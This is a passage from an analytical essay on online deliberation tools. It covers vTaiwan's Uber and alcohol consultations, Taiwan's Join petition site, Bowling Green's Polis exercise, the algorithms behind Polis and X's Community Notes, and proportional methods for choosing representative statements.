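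The records suggest that the participants agreed on these points by confirming ideas the organisers had given them. This differs from the usual account, repeated by MIT Technology Review, in which the two sides found the points gradually by rewriting their statements to attract votes from their opponents. On 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, a moderator entered statements saying that Uber should pay local tax, that its drivers should have insurance and be able to work for different companies, and that its cars should carry clear markings. Tang summarised the final consensus as tax, visible registration and insurance. The process was still useful, because each side could see that the other accepted these points, and Chen's proposal did come from a participant. But the agreement is weak evidence that the crowd found a solution nobody had thought of.

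The timestamps in the voting records confirm that people voted in the summer of 2015, but accounts disagree about when the consultation happened. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) places it in 2018, apparently because the overview it cites appeared that year. Participedia gives 2016, when the government acted on the results. The European Democracy Hub says vTaiwan broke a six-year deadlock, but Uber had been in Taiwan for only two years by 2015.

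Officials, transport academics, Uber, a large taxi company and a drivers' association met on 27 August 2015. Tang put the attendance at 1,875, including people who followed online. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to go over its insurance with the transport minister. The taxi company promised better service if it could vary its prices with demand.

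### What the government adopted

On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. It planned to let taxis be colors other than yellow and to allow app-based services that did not undercut existing fares. The resulting scheme for app-based taxis began that December, according to the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates the others. The scheme met the demand for registration and brought insurance, because licensed operators must insure their passengers. A separate reform in 2017 required foreign companies to register for sales tax on digital services sold to Taiwanese consumers.

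But the scheme covered only licensed taxis. UberX still used private cars, and Tang acknowledged that Uber had not yet kept its promises. In November 2016 legislators from the ruling party proposed raising the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, then worth nearly US$800,000. In an open letter to the president, *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信* (2016), Uber protested that the highway authority had also asked app stores, without a court ruling, to remove Uber's app.

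The higher fines became law in January 2017, and Uber stopped its private-car service in February. It returned in April with cars from rental companies, according to a second Control Yuan report. In 2019 the transport ministry moved to restrict that arrangement too. Uber complained in its post *Service Continues* that the ministry had shut drivers, rental companies, customers and platforms out of the consultation. That December Uber changed its service to comply and began working with licensed taxi fleets. Tang has since described the outcome as a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter, while ordinary taxis can charge more at busy times.

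vTaiwan's statements therefore influenced the terms on which Uber could operate. They did not settle the question that had brought taxi drivers into the streets, which was whether an ordinary person may carry paying passengers in a private car. Someone who wanted UberX legalised and someone who wanted it shut down could both agree that vehicles should have to register. The government answered the harder question itself, with fines.

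The public may not have agreed with that answer. In December the Taipei Times (2016) reported a poll in which 76.4 per cent of residents of Taiwan's six main cities wanted Uber to stay in the market, whereas the larger opinion group on Polis was critical of Uber. The poll and Polis measured different things, but Polis participants chose to take part, so the size of a group among them is a poor guide to public opinion.

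### A bill that disappeared

Taiwan's finance ministry had decided to legalise online alcohol sales about four years before vTaiwan took up the subject, but merchants, online retailers and groups worried about children buying alcohol could not agree on the rules. In March 2016 about 450 people began discussing them on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended limiting sales to a few websites, accepting only credit cards and making buyers collect their orders from convenience stores. By late April the government had put these ideas into a bill and sent it to parliament.

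In May a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, and her government withdrew all the bills awaiting approval. MIT Technology Review found in 2018 that the alcohol bill had never become law. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, from Tang's government office, PDIS, leaves this out and lists the alcohol rules among vTaiwan's achievements.

Other claims have grown as people repeated them. According to vTaiwan's website in August 2018, 80 per cent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action", a phrase that could include a bill that later failed. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the 26 cases as 26 pieces of legislation, and Participedia reports that the government has carried out over 80 per cent of vTaiwan's proposals. Some laws did pass. Nesta, a British innovation charity, lists one on closely held companies, and another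 lets financial firms test new products under looser rules.

According to Participedia, vTaiwan's mailing list had 200,000 people on it, and individual Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300. Several accounts give the mailing list figure as the number of participants, but even if all 26 cases had drawn 2,300 different people each, the total would be under 60,000.

### No duty to act

The government never had to adopt vTaiwan's recommendations, although the Computational Democracy Project stresses in *vTaiwan* that staff from the relevant agencies had to take part in the discussions. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth". A bill that parliament considered in 2018 would have obliged the government to support open consultations on the digital economy, but it never passed.

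Vogt writes that in the early years the premier had made reluctant ministries take part. President Tsai's government used vTaiwan only for digital issues. C. L. Kao, one of g0v's founders, thought the government should have tried it on pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people. He also warned that if the government ignored the results, people would see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of openness. According to Tang, most of the volunteers switched to pandemic work in 2020.

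Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Hsu as saying that the platform had played no part in major decisions since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously". Even a draft of the book Tang co-wrote attributed the decline to the effort involved, the narrow range of subjects and the lack of any mandate for the government to respond. In a March chat log published by g0v (2024), a volunteer who had found this passage asked the others whether they should help revise it.

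### The Join platform

Tang has called vTaiwan a prototype, parts of which went into Join, a petition site that the government runs. The National Development Council, a planning agency, launched Join in 2015. Citizens can start petitions on subjects well beyond the digital economy, and if a petition collects 5,000 signatures, the agency responsible has to explain point by point what it accepts or rejects. Each ministry has participation officers who help with this. A ministry could keep an issue from being discussed on vTaiwan by declining to take part, but it has to respond to a Join petition that gets enough signatures.

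By 2018 nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join, and they tended to be older and less interested in technology than vTaiwan's participants. Few of their petitions get a formal answer, and that answer can be no. The European Democracy Hub counts 13,853 proposals up to June 2022, of which 289, about 2 per cent, reached the threshold for a formal answer.

Join has also used Polis, including for a petition that demanded caning for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted in the discussion. At first they split into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too lenient. They eventually agreed on statements about preventing these crimes, for example with locks that stop a drunk person from starting a car. A yes-or-no petition could not have produced that result, but as with Uber, people reached agreement by setting aside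 the question that divided them.

### vTaiwan since the government left

vTaiwan entered 2026 as a small volunteer group. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that it has five to seven active members, no direct government support and about 50 people at an average event. Yang and Bachmann, who advised the group, studied its discussion of AI regulation in December 2024. First, 104 people voted on Polis, which found five opinion groups. The organisers then took five divisive statements to a workshop in Taipei, where 44 people who had chosen to come rated them, discussed them and rated them again.

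Participants rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating rose from −0.17 to 0.69 for the statement that governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes. For the statement that AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, more than half of the participants changed their rating, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34.

Yang and Bachmann conclude that discussion reduced polarisation and built consensus. The second claim is generous, because their consensus index, which rises as people's ratings move closer together, went up only from 0.41 to 0.43 for the statement about stereotypes. They also admit that seeing the group's ratings on a screen may have drawn participants towards the prevailing opinion. The study had no comparison group and no information about participants' backgrounds. People clearly changed their minds,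 but 44 volunteers are too few to predict what the public would do.

The group presented its findings to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and its coordinator says some of the feedback appears in the commission's advice on the country's AI law. He also says the group has no figures on how many policies it has influenced. To get a government response to its work on a fraud law, the group filed a petition on Join and collected enough signatures.

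### Bowling Green

In 2025 Bowling Green, a fast-growing city in Kentucky, used Polis to help prepare a 25-year plan. Local officials worked with the Computational Democracy Project and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Vogt reports that more than 7,700 residents took part over a month and submitted nearly 4,000 ideas. He puts turnout at about 10 per cent of the city's population, but the plan covers all of Warren County, where the share is closer to 6 per cent. Both figures are far higher than turnout at an ordinary town hall meeting. An AI tool called Sensemaker analysed the results, so officials had much less to read.

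Residents agreed overwhelmingly on redeveloping the riverfront and dealing with traffic. Officials then formed planning groups, which wrote a vision document for the county, and some private developers are changing their building plans to match the results. No new laws or regulations followed, though the officials had asked for ideas, not legislation. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach because almost everyone would like less traffic. Local officials still have to make choices that a list of popular ideas doesn't settle, such as whether to widen a road through somebody's garden or raise a tax to pay for buses.

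### Hidden agreement or willing officials

Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, argued that the alcohol dispute ended quickly because the two sides had never had a chance to engage with each other's ideas. On this view, the method finds agreement that ordinary politics has missed. The timing supports his view, since the dispute had been deadlocked for years and then led to a bill in less than two months.

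The other explanation is that results matter only where officials already want them. In December 2016 the transport ministry was demanding that Uber accept regulation, pay tax and buy insurance, according to the Taipei Times. Tang named almost exactly the same points as the public's consensus. The ministry might have taken them from the consultation, but a moderator had written most of them down before voting began.

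vTaiwan also needed a willing government body before it could start, so it mostly took up disputes that some part of the government wanted to resolve. This alone would produce a high success rate, just as the leaders of the Five Star Movement rarely lost referendums that they had chosen to hold. Decide Madrid, a Spanish site where residents could make their own proposals, had a very different record. Noveck reports that one of its 28,000 proposals became policy.

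The two explanations are compatible. Finding agreement seems to help officials who want to act but are stuck, as the finance ministry was over alcohol. It does much less to persuade officials who do not want to act, and in none of the cases described here did a government adopt a result it had opposed. Vogt makes a similar point about the United States, where polls already show, without any special software, that 80 to 90 per cent of people support background checks for all gun sales, yet Congress has not required them.

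Making the results binding would fix the problem Hsu described but create another. The 1,737 people who voted on Uber had volunteered, and moderators had edited the statements put to them, so the voters had a weaker claim to write a transport law than an elected parliament. Vogt suggests that legislatures commit only to considering every recommendation such a process produces. Under that rule, President Tsai's government could still have withdrawn the alcohol bill in 2016, but parliament would have had to consider the recommendations.

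## How Polis finds agreement, and what 119 conversations show

Officials in Taiwan and Bowling Green relied on Polis to learn where people agreed. The results depend on how Polis forms opinion groups, how it scores agreement across them, and which statements people saw.

The developers started work in 2012. Participedia's *Polis* (2023) traces the design to two protest movements whose crowds had trouble communicating, Iran's in 2009–10 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011.

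### From votes to a map

A convener writes a short introduction and enters some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the developers' own account, explain what happens next. The program stores the votes in a table, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. A consultation about a town centre might begin like this:

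| | Ban cars from the high street | Add a bus lane | Build a car park | Plant more trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Emil | 1 | | −1 | 1 |
| Farah | −1 | −1 | | 1 |
| Goran | −1 | | 1 | 0 |

Real tables have many more gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes cast on that statement. Dana has not voted on the trees, so the program gives her 0.67, the average of 1, 1 and 0.

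Principal component analysis, a standard method, then reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Here the first direction would run from people who want fewer cars to people who want more parking. The trees would barely affect it, because nobody voted against them. Each participant gets two coordinates, which Polis plots as a point on a map.

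The map leaves out much of the variation in votes, including more than 70 per cent of it in vTaiwan's consultation on Uber. The first direction in that consultation separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation. The second, which roughly matched attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2 per cent.

Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so people who cast few votes land near the centre whatever they think. It therefore drops most participants with fewer than seven votes. For the others, it multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of C/P, where C is the number of statements and P is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". In the Uber consultation, the seven-vote minimum and the moderators'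 cuts left 1,238 participants and 98 statements, about half the statements submitted.

Finally, the program looks for opinion groups. To find two, it places two centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It does the same for three, four and five groups. It then picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation, with participants close to their own group and far from the nearest other group.

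None of these steps uses the wording of the statements, so vTaiwan could run the program in Chinese without changing it. But the program also counts ten versions of the same complaint as ten separate statements, which gives that complaint more influence on the map.

### Scoring agreement across groups

The developers give their formula in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

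(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted and stop a single vote from producing 0 or 100 per cent. A pass counts as a vote without agreement, so it lowers the score.

The opening section's example had a bloc of 60 people and a bloc of 40. Everyone in the larger bloc and nobody in the smaller one supported statement A, while 55 per cent of each bloc supported statement B. If everybody votes, the scores are as follows.

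| | Bloc of 60 | Bloc of 40 | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 61/62 = 0.98 | 1/42 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statement B | 34/62 = 0.55 | 23/42 = 0.55 | 0.30 |

B scores much higher than A, although A has five more supporters. The Computational Democracy Project says the score is meant to work this way, so that even a small group united against a statement can keep it from ranking high.

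The score is useful for ranking statements within one conversation but means little on its own, because it depends on the number of groups. Support of 80 per cent in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. A high rank also doesn't guarantee a majority in each group. Support of 95 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another gives 0.38, which is higher than the 0.36 given by 60 per cent in both.

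In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) imagine two statements. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve the first, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve the second. The second does better on cross-party tests, including the Polis formula, where it scores 0.105 against 0.08 for the first. Yet most people in both parties do not approve it, so the statement that ranks highest on such tests may only be the one that divides people least.

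The developers also warn that the score, like the cross-group test in the opening section, depends on how people are divided into groups. If the program split the bloc of 60 into two groups of 30, with 30 of B's supporters in one and 3 in the other, B's score would fall from 0.30 to 0.07.

### How little of a conversation each person sees

In August 2026 Lodewijk Gelauff, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, published *It Takes Three to Converse*, the largest study of how Polis conversations work in practice. He searched the web for data that conveners had made public and found 271 usable conversations. He excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, and eight others, mostly as a precaution. That left 119.

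The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, and lasted 11 days. The largest, run in 2018 by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants. The 119 conversations are not a random sample of Polis conversations, because their conveners had to publish the data and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

Gelauff found two kinds of conversation. In 48, the list of statements was short, usually because the convener admitted few new ones. The median list had 85 statements, and the median participant voted on 93 per cent of those available at the time. In 64 others, the list kept growing and reached a median of 208 statements. The median participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available. The number of votes per person hardly differed, at 33 for short lists and 27 for long ones, and the median first visit lasted 226 seconds in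 both. About one participant in twelve made a second visit.

Opinion groups are supposed to contain people who voted alike, but two people who each vote on a random 15 per cent of 208 statements will have voted on about five of the same statements. A short list gives much better evidence of who agrees with whom, but also more control to the convener over what people can agree on.

Timing also affects which statements people vote on. People who come on the first day won't see statements written on the fifth unless they return, and early statements have more time to collect votes.

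### Who writes the statements and who removes them

Conveners entered a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation, and these made up 17.6 per cent of the final list in the median conversation. That share understates their importance, because the first participants have little else to vote on. In 61 per cent of conversations, the convener added more statements later.

Disagree votes made up 29.4 per cent of the votes on these opening statements, compared with 17.0 per cent of the votes on statements participants wrote. Conveners may include controversial claims to find out where people differ, or participants may copy the tone of the popular statements they have just seen. Gelauff could not tell which explanation is right.

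Conveners can also block statements. Under strict moderation, participants see a new statement only after the convener approves it. Otherwise it appears at once, and the convener can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations whose policy is known, 59 used strict moderation. Across 112 conversations, conveners rejected about 45 per cent of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted, though a few large conversations account for much of this. Polis does not tell participants whether a convener has accepted their statements.

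Conveners could abuse this power by removing opinions they dislike. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had already drawn at least ten votes with accepted ones that had a similar number. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mainly because more people had passed. Disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests conveners mostly removed confusing or irrelevant statements. But the comparison cannot cover statements that a strict moderator blocked before anyone voted, when censorship would be easiest.

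### Why agreeable statements get more votes

Participants cannot choose which statement to vote on next. Polis picks one at random, giving some a better chance than others. The weight of each statement is

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where S is the number of votes so far, a is (agree votes + 1)/(S + 2), and p is (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last term gives new statements a chance. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

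The developers want to use people's limited time well by showing statements that help to place participants on the map or that may win wide agreement. Statements that people frequently pass on appear less often, because a pass may mean that the wording is unclear. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* says the developers are still discussing whether this penalises experts who use technical terms.

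The formula strongly favors statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements have the same E and ten votes each, all agree for one and all disagree for the other. Their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12, so after squaring, the popular statement is 121 times as likely to appear next. With five votes each it would be 36 times as likely, and with 30 votes each, 961 times.

Wording can therefore decide whether an opinion gets noticed. If everyone in a town opposes selling the park, the statement "The council should keep the park" will spread quickly and "The council should sell the park" will hardly be seen, although the votes on both express the same view. A proposal that a few early voters reject may never reach the people who would have liked it. Because participants keep seeing popular statements, they may think the town is more united than it is.

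In the 119 conversations, 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement, so it is unremarkable for a consultation to find points of agreement. The formula that influences which statements appear may not be the main reason for this agreement, because Polis has not always used it. Before January 2018 every statement had the same chance of appearing, so the formula did not affect the Uber consultation. A programming error made the chances equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. Conveners who relied on the documentation in those months would have misdescribed how their own consultations selected statements.

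The error created a natural experiment. If statements were as popular while the error was in place as they were without it, people probably write popular statements whatever the software does. Gelauff has proposed this comparison, but it requires knowing which conversations the error affected.

Polis also assumes that people agree with what they write, so it automatically records an agree vote from each statement's author. Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting authors' opinions from their other votes. Among 6,980 statements with enough data, the method predicted that 18.5 per cent of authors would disagree with their own statement. Some of those predictions must be wrong, but a person may submit an opinion to see how others react or to put the other side's case. One false vote matters when a statement has only five or six votes.

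### "The public falls into two groups"

News reports on Polis often begin with the number of opinion groups. In 85 of the 114 conversations with a reported number, it was two. Polis always chooses between two and five groups, so it divides participants even when their opinions don't form distinct groups. If it looked for two groups in the heights of a thousand adults, it would return the tall and the short, though most people are close to the average.

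The reported number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrived. Polis recalculates the groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result. It changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. This keeps the map stable while people are looking at it, but the final grouping may not best fit the final votes.

Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone. The result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. The share of conversations with two groups fell from about 75 per cent to 62.5 per cent. He does not say that his numbers are more accurate, but if two reasonable calculations disagree in more than a third of cases, the number of groups is weak evidence about how a public divides. Nobody can check the original groupings, because the published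 data leave out the intermediate steps.

A careful convener could say that the participants who cast enough votes on the statements the convener allowed divide more clearly into two groups than into three, four or five.

Claims of agreement can be much more reliable when support is very high. If 95 per cent of voters agree with a statement, then at least 75 per cent must agree in any group that makes up a fifth of them, however the program draws the groups. The proposal to use Uber's arrival to improve taxi services had about 95 per cent support. Support of 55 per cent gives no such guarantee. Gelauff advises conveners to write down their moderation policy in advance and to analyse the votes again after the conversation closes.

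### The case for banning replies

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes two reasons that Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders, has given for not letting people reply. In a 2022 interview he said that most people on social media read without writing, so a written discussion involves only a few of them, but almost anyone can click a button. In 2016 he had written that removing replies "gets you a matrix", a table that computers analyse well. Small and colleagues add that without threads, it is harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

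The first reason has good support. Only 15.8 per cent of the participants in Gelauff's data wrote a statement, but the rest influenced the result. In the Vermont town meetings that Dahl described, about two-thirds of those present said nothing until the vote.

The ban also severely limits discussion. Participants can ask what a statement means, correct a false premise or answer an objection only by writing a separate statement that the other person may never see. The median participant cast 28 votes in just under four minutes, or about eight or nine seconds per vote. People might change their minds in that time, but they can hardly weigh reasons together. Polis is better at aggregating opinions than at supporting deliberation. The Computational Democracy Project partly accepts this, since it says conveners usually take the results into a dialogue among citizens, interested parties or officials.

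### Broad agreement and bland agreement

Rogier de la Rive Box's Dutch civic association tried Polis once and gave it up. He told Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, that he doubted "consensus" was the right word because he saw "no substantive connections between the statements". One disappointed convener's view is weak evidence, but statements can each be popular without together forming a policy. Connor argues that such systems risk creating "illusions of consensus", especially when a language model writes generic statements that almost anyone could accept.

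In the Uber consultation, agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's critics rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated well enough, but agreed that fair regulation mattered. Small and colleagues consider such findings a strength of Polis, because a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed them.

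Such agreement is useful only if it still has substance once people have set aside what divides them. Almost everybody agreed that safety was the top priority and that UberX drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers, so group-informed consensus would give both statements high scores. The safety statement is bland, because nobody would argue the opposite, and it doesn't help a minister decide anything. The insurance statement is more useful because a law can require the insurance, and people on both sides accepted it even though somebody has to pay for it.

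A convener can test for blandness by asking who would lose if the government acted on a statement, or by adding a price to the statement and asking people to vote again. If support for better buses disappears when the statement mentions a tax, the original agreement was bland. According to the Computational Democracy Project, participants' statements tend to become more specific and practical as a conversation goes on.

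When its developers described Polis in 2021, it also had no measure of how much people cared about each statement, though they planned to let participants mark statements as important. Without such a measure, a list of shared opinions may consist of things nobody wants very much. The list will also leave out whatever matters most to one group but is not shared by the others, which proportional selection methods try to include.

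### How Community Notes tests for agreement

X (formerly Twitter) uses a related test to decide which corrections to show. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a majority of raters decided whether a note was shown. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that X switched in March 2022 to a test that requires support from people with different points of view.

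The program does not ask raters about their politics. It explains each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is an average that applies to all ratings.
- i_u is the generosity of the user who gave the rating.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note, once the other terms have been taken into account.
- f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

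The computer searches for the values that come closest to the real ratings. Suppose μ is 0.20, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Two notes each receive 100 ratings, 90 of them from the same side.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Shared note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

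For the partisan note, 0.20 + i_n + f_n must equal 0.90 on one side, and 0.20 + i_n − f_n must equal 0 on the other, so i_n = 0.25 and f_n = 0.45. The note has the higher average only because more of its raters came from the side that favors it. The basic rule requires i_n of at least 0.40 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. X would therefore publish the shared note and hold back the partisan one, whose i_n is too low.

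Polis sorts people into groups and multiplies the groups' support together, whereas Community Notes places each person on a line and subtracts the support that shared viewpoints explain. Both infer who disagrees with whom from the votes, so both can miss a division that their groups or line cannot represent.

### Helpful notes that stay hidden

Few notes pass the test. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that X had published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7 per cent. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. Meta publishes about 6 per cent of the notes written in its version of the system for Facebook and Instagram.

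Many unpublished notes probably should stay unpublished, but a large number just have too few ratings. To keep a few friendly raters from getting a note published, the program in effect adds about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. To be published, a note with k ratings must therefore average at least 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), after the program adjusts for its raters' generosity and viewpoints. That minimum is 0.44 with 100 ratings and 0.76 with ten.

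Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had passed the main model's other checks. About a third of them, 178,783, would have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Most were unlikely to receive more. Among those at least six months old, 69 per cent had received none from established raters after their third day.

Judging by readers' ratings, tens of thousands of hidden notes were about as good as some that X published. Laprevotte tested a looser rule, which publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes X had published before. This would have added 35,945 notes, or 39 per cent. To judge their quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes at random, since people who find a note themselves tend to have opinions about its subject. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the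 time, compared with 86.5 per cent for notes that only X's rule published and 90.8 per cent for everything X published.

Truong and colleagues ran X's program on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater judged every note, the program missed 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. With ratings spread as thinly as on X, it missed more than 40 per cent in every scenario, even though all the raters were honest. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, but they suggest that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem.

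Notes on X pass the test least often on controversial subjects, where agreement would be most valuable. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X published 27 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, but 6.7 per cent of those about immigration and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. A warning about a fake investment scheme is useful, but hardly anyone would dispute it.

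Part of the difficulty may be that X places everyone on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from the one between left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. If a note cites a health agency to correct a claim about vaccines, readers on the left and right who trust the agency may both find it helpful, while sceptics on both sides do not. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided people little over institutions, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

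Even if the model had a second line, X would not publish these notes under its current rule, because their helpfulness scores would still be low. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. X is right to wait for the sceptics if the aim is consensus, but if the aim is to correct false claims, waiting lets the sceptics keep an accurate note hidden by refusing to believe its source.

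Waiting also does harm, since the misleading post stays up without a correction. Published notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) point out in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that most note writers see most of their notes fail, which may discourage them from writing more. Since July 2025 people have also been able to submit notes written by AI, which makes notes easier to produce but doesn't supply the human ratings they need.

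Publishing more notes would make it harder for cheats to block notes but easier for them to get their own choices published. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted under X's present rules, but only 5.6 per cent with the looser rule added. Five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published with the looser rule, up from 4.0 per cent. A false correction that appears to have the approval of both political sides could do more harm than a good one that is never published.

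## Choosing a few statements that represent everyone

Residents of Bowling Green submitted nearly 4,000 ideas, far more than a council can discuss. Someone has to cut a list that long to one page, and the method determines whose views the council sees. Ranking statements by cross-group support, as Polis's group-informed consensus does, tends to leave out whatever the groups disagree about. Ranking them by total approval can fill the page with one bloc's opinions. Proportional selection gives each body of opinion a share of the list that roughly matches its share of the participants, as proportional elections do with seats in a parliament.

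### Five places for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people have voted on dozens of statements about their town centre, and the council will read five. Sixty people approve every statement for fewer cars, and the other 40 approve every statement for more parking. Each statement for fewer cars has 60 approvals and each statement for more parking has 40, so the five most popular all come from the larger group.

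Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that the same thing would happen if the blocs were 51 and 49, and that Polis's list of the most widely supported statements works this way. Polis also reports the statements that set each opinion group apart, which helps the smaller bloc but doesn't guarantee it a fair share.

Halpern and colleagues treat the statements as candidates for a committee, so that they can use voting rules designed for electing committees. One such rule is proportional approval voting, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each additional statement that a person approves adds less to a list's score. A list earns 1 point from a person who approves one of its statements, 1 + 1/2 from a person who approves two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 from a person who approves three, and so on. The list with the most points wins.

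| Places for the 60 | Places for the 40 | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 73 | 163 |

The larger bloc gets three places and the smaller bloc two, because a fourth statement against cars would add only 60 × 1/4 = 15 points, while a second statement for parking adds 40 × 1/2 = 20. The rule uses each person's own votes and doesn't require sorting people into blocs, so it avoids a weakness of group-informed consensus, whose results change when the software draws the groups differently.

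### What a large enough group can claim

In 2017, Haris Aziz and other computer scientists introduced a standard called justified representation for judging whether a list wrongly leaves out a group. If n people are choosing k statements, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one place. A list meets the standard if every group of at least n/k people who all approve a common statement includes someone who approves a statement on the list. In the example, n/k is 100/5 = 20. The forty people who want parking approve the same statements, so a list with none of those statements fails.

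*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes GreedyCC, a simple rule that always meets the standard. The rule starts with nobody represented.

1. Find the statement that the largest number of unrepresented people approve.
2. If at least n/k of them approve it, add it to the list and count all its supporters as represented.
3. Repeat until no statement qualifies, then fill any remaining places however you like.

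Each addition accounts for at least n/k people, so the list can't fill up while a group with a claim is still unrepresented. But the last step shows how weak the standard is. In the example, the program would add one statement against cars, which represents all sixty people in that group, and one for parking, which represents the other forty. It could then give the remaining three places to the parking bloc, and 40 per cent of the people would have 80 per cent of the list. A platitude makes the standard even easier to meet. If everyone approves "The town centre should be pleasant", any list that includes it passes.

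The standard can also leave most of a group unrepresented, because it requires only one member to be satisfied. Requiring that every member approve at least one chosen statement would be fairer but is sometimes impossible. Suppose nine people have three places to fill, so any three who approve the same statement deserve one place. People 1 to 3 approve statement A, 3 to 5 approve B, 5 to 7 approve C, and 7 to 9 approve D. People 1, 4, 6 and 8 each approve only one statement, each a different one, so satisfying all of them would take four places.

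Extended justified representation is a stronger standard that rules out the lopsided list. If a group is large enough for two places and its members agree on two statements, at least one member must approve two statements on the list, and likewise for three or more. The sixty can therefore claim three places and the forty two, so only a three-to-two split passes. Proportional approval voting always meets this standard. Finding the list with the most points can take a computer far too long when there are many statements, but Aziz and others showed that improving a list one swap at a time is fast and gives the same guarantee.

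The convener still decides how long the list is, which determines the smallest minority with a right to a place. Among 100 people, that minority is 20 if the list has five places and ten if it has ten.

Proportional selection gives groups places according to their share of the participants, who may have selected themselves. This protects minorities from being shut out, but it also rewards any organisation that can bring enough of its own people. If 25 members of a motoring club joined the original hundred, each of the five places would require 125/5 = 25 people, so the club could claim one for any statement its members agreed on. In a ranking by approval, 25 newcomers with their own cause would get no places.

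### Missing votes

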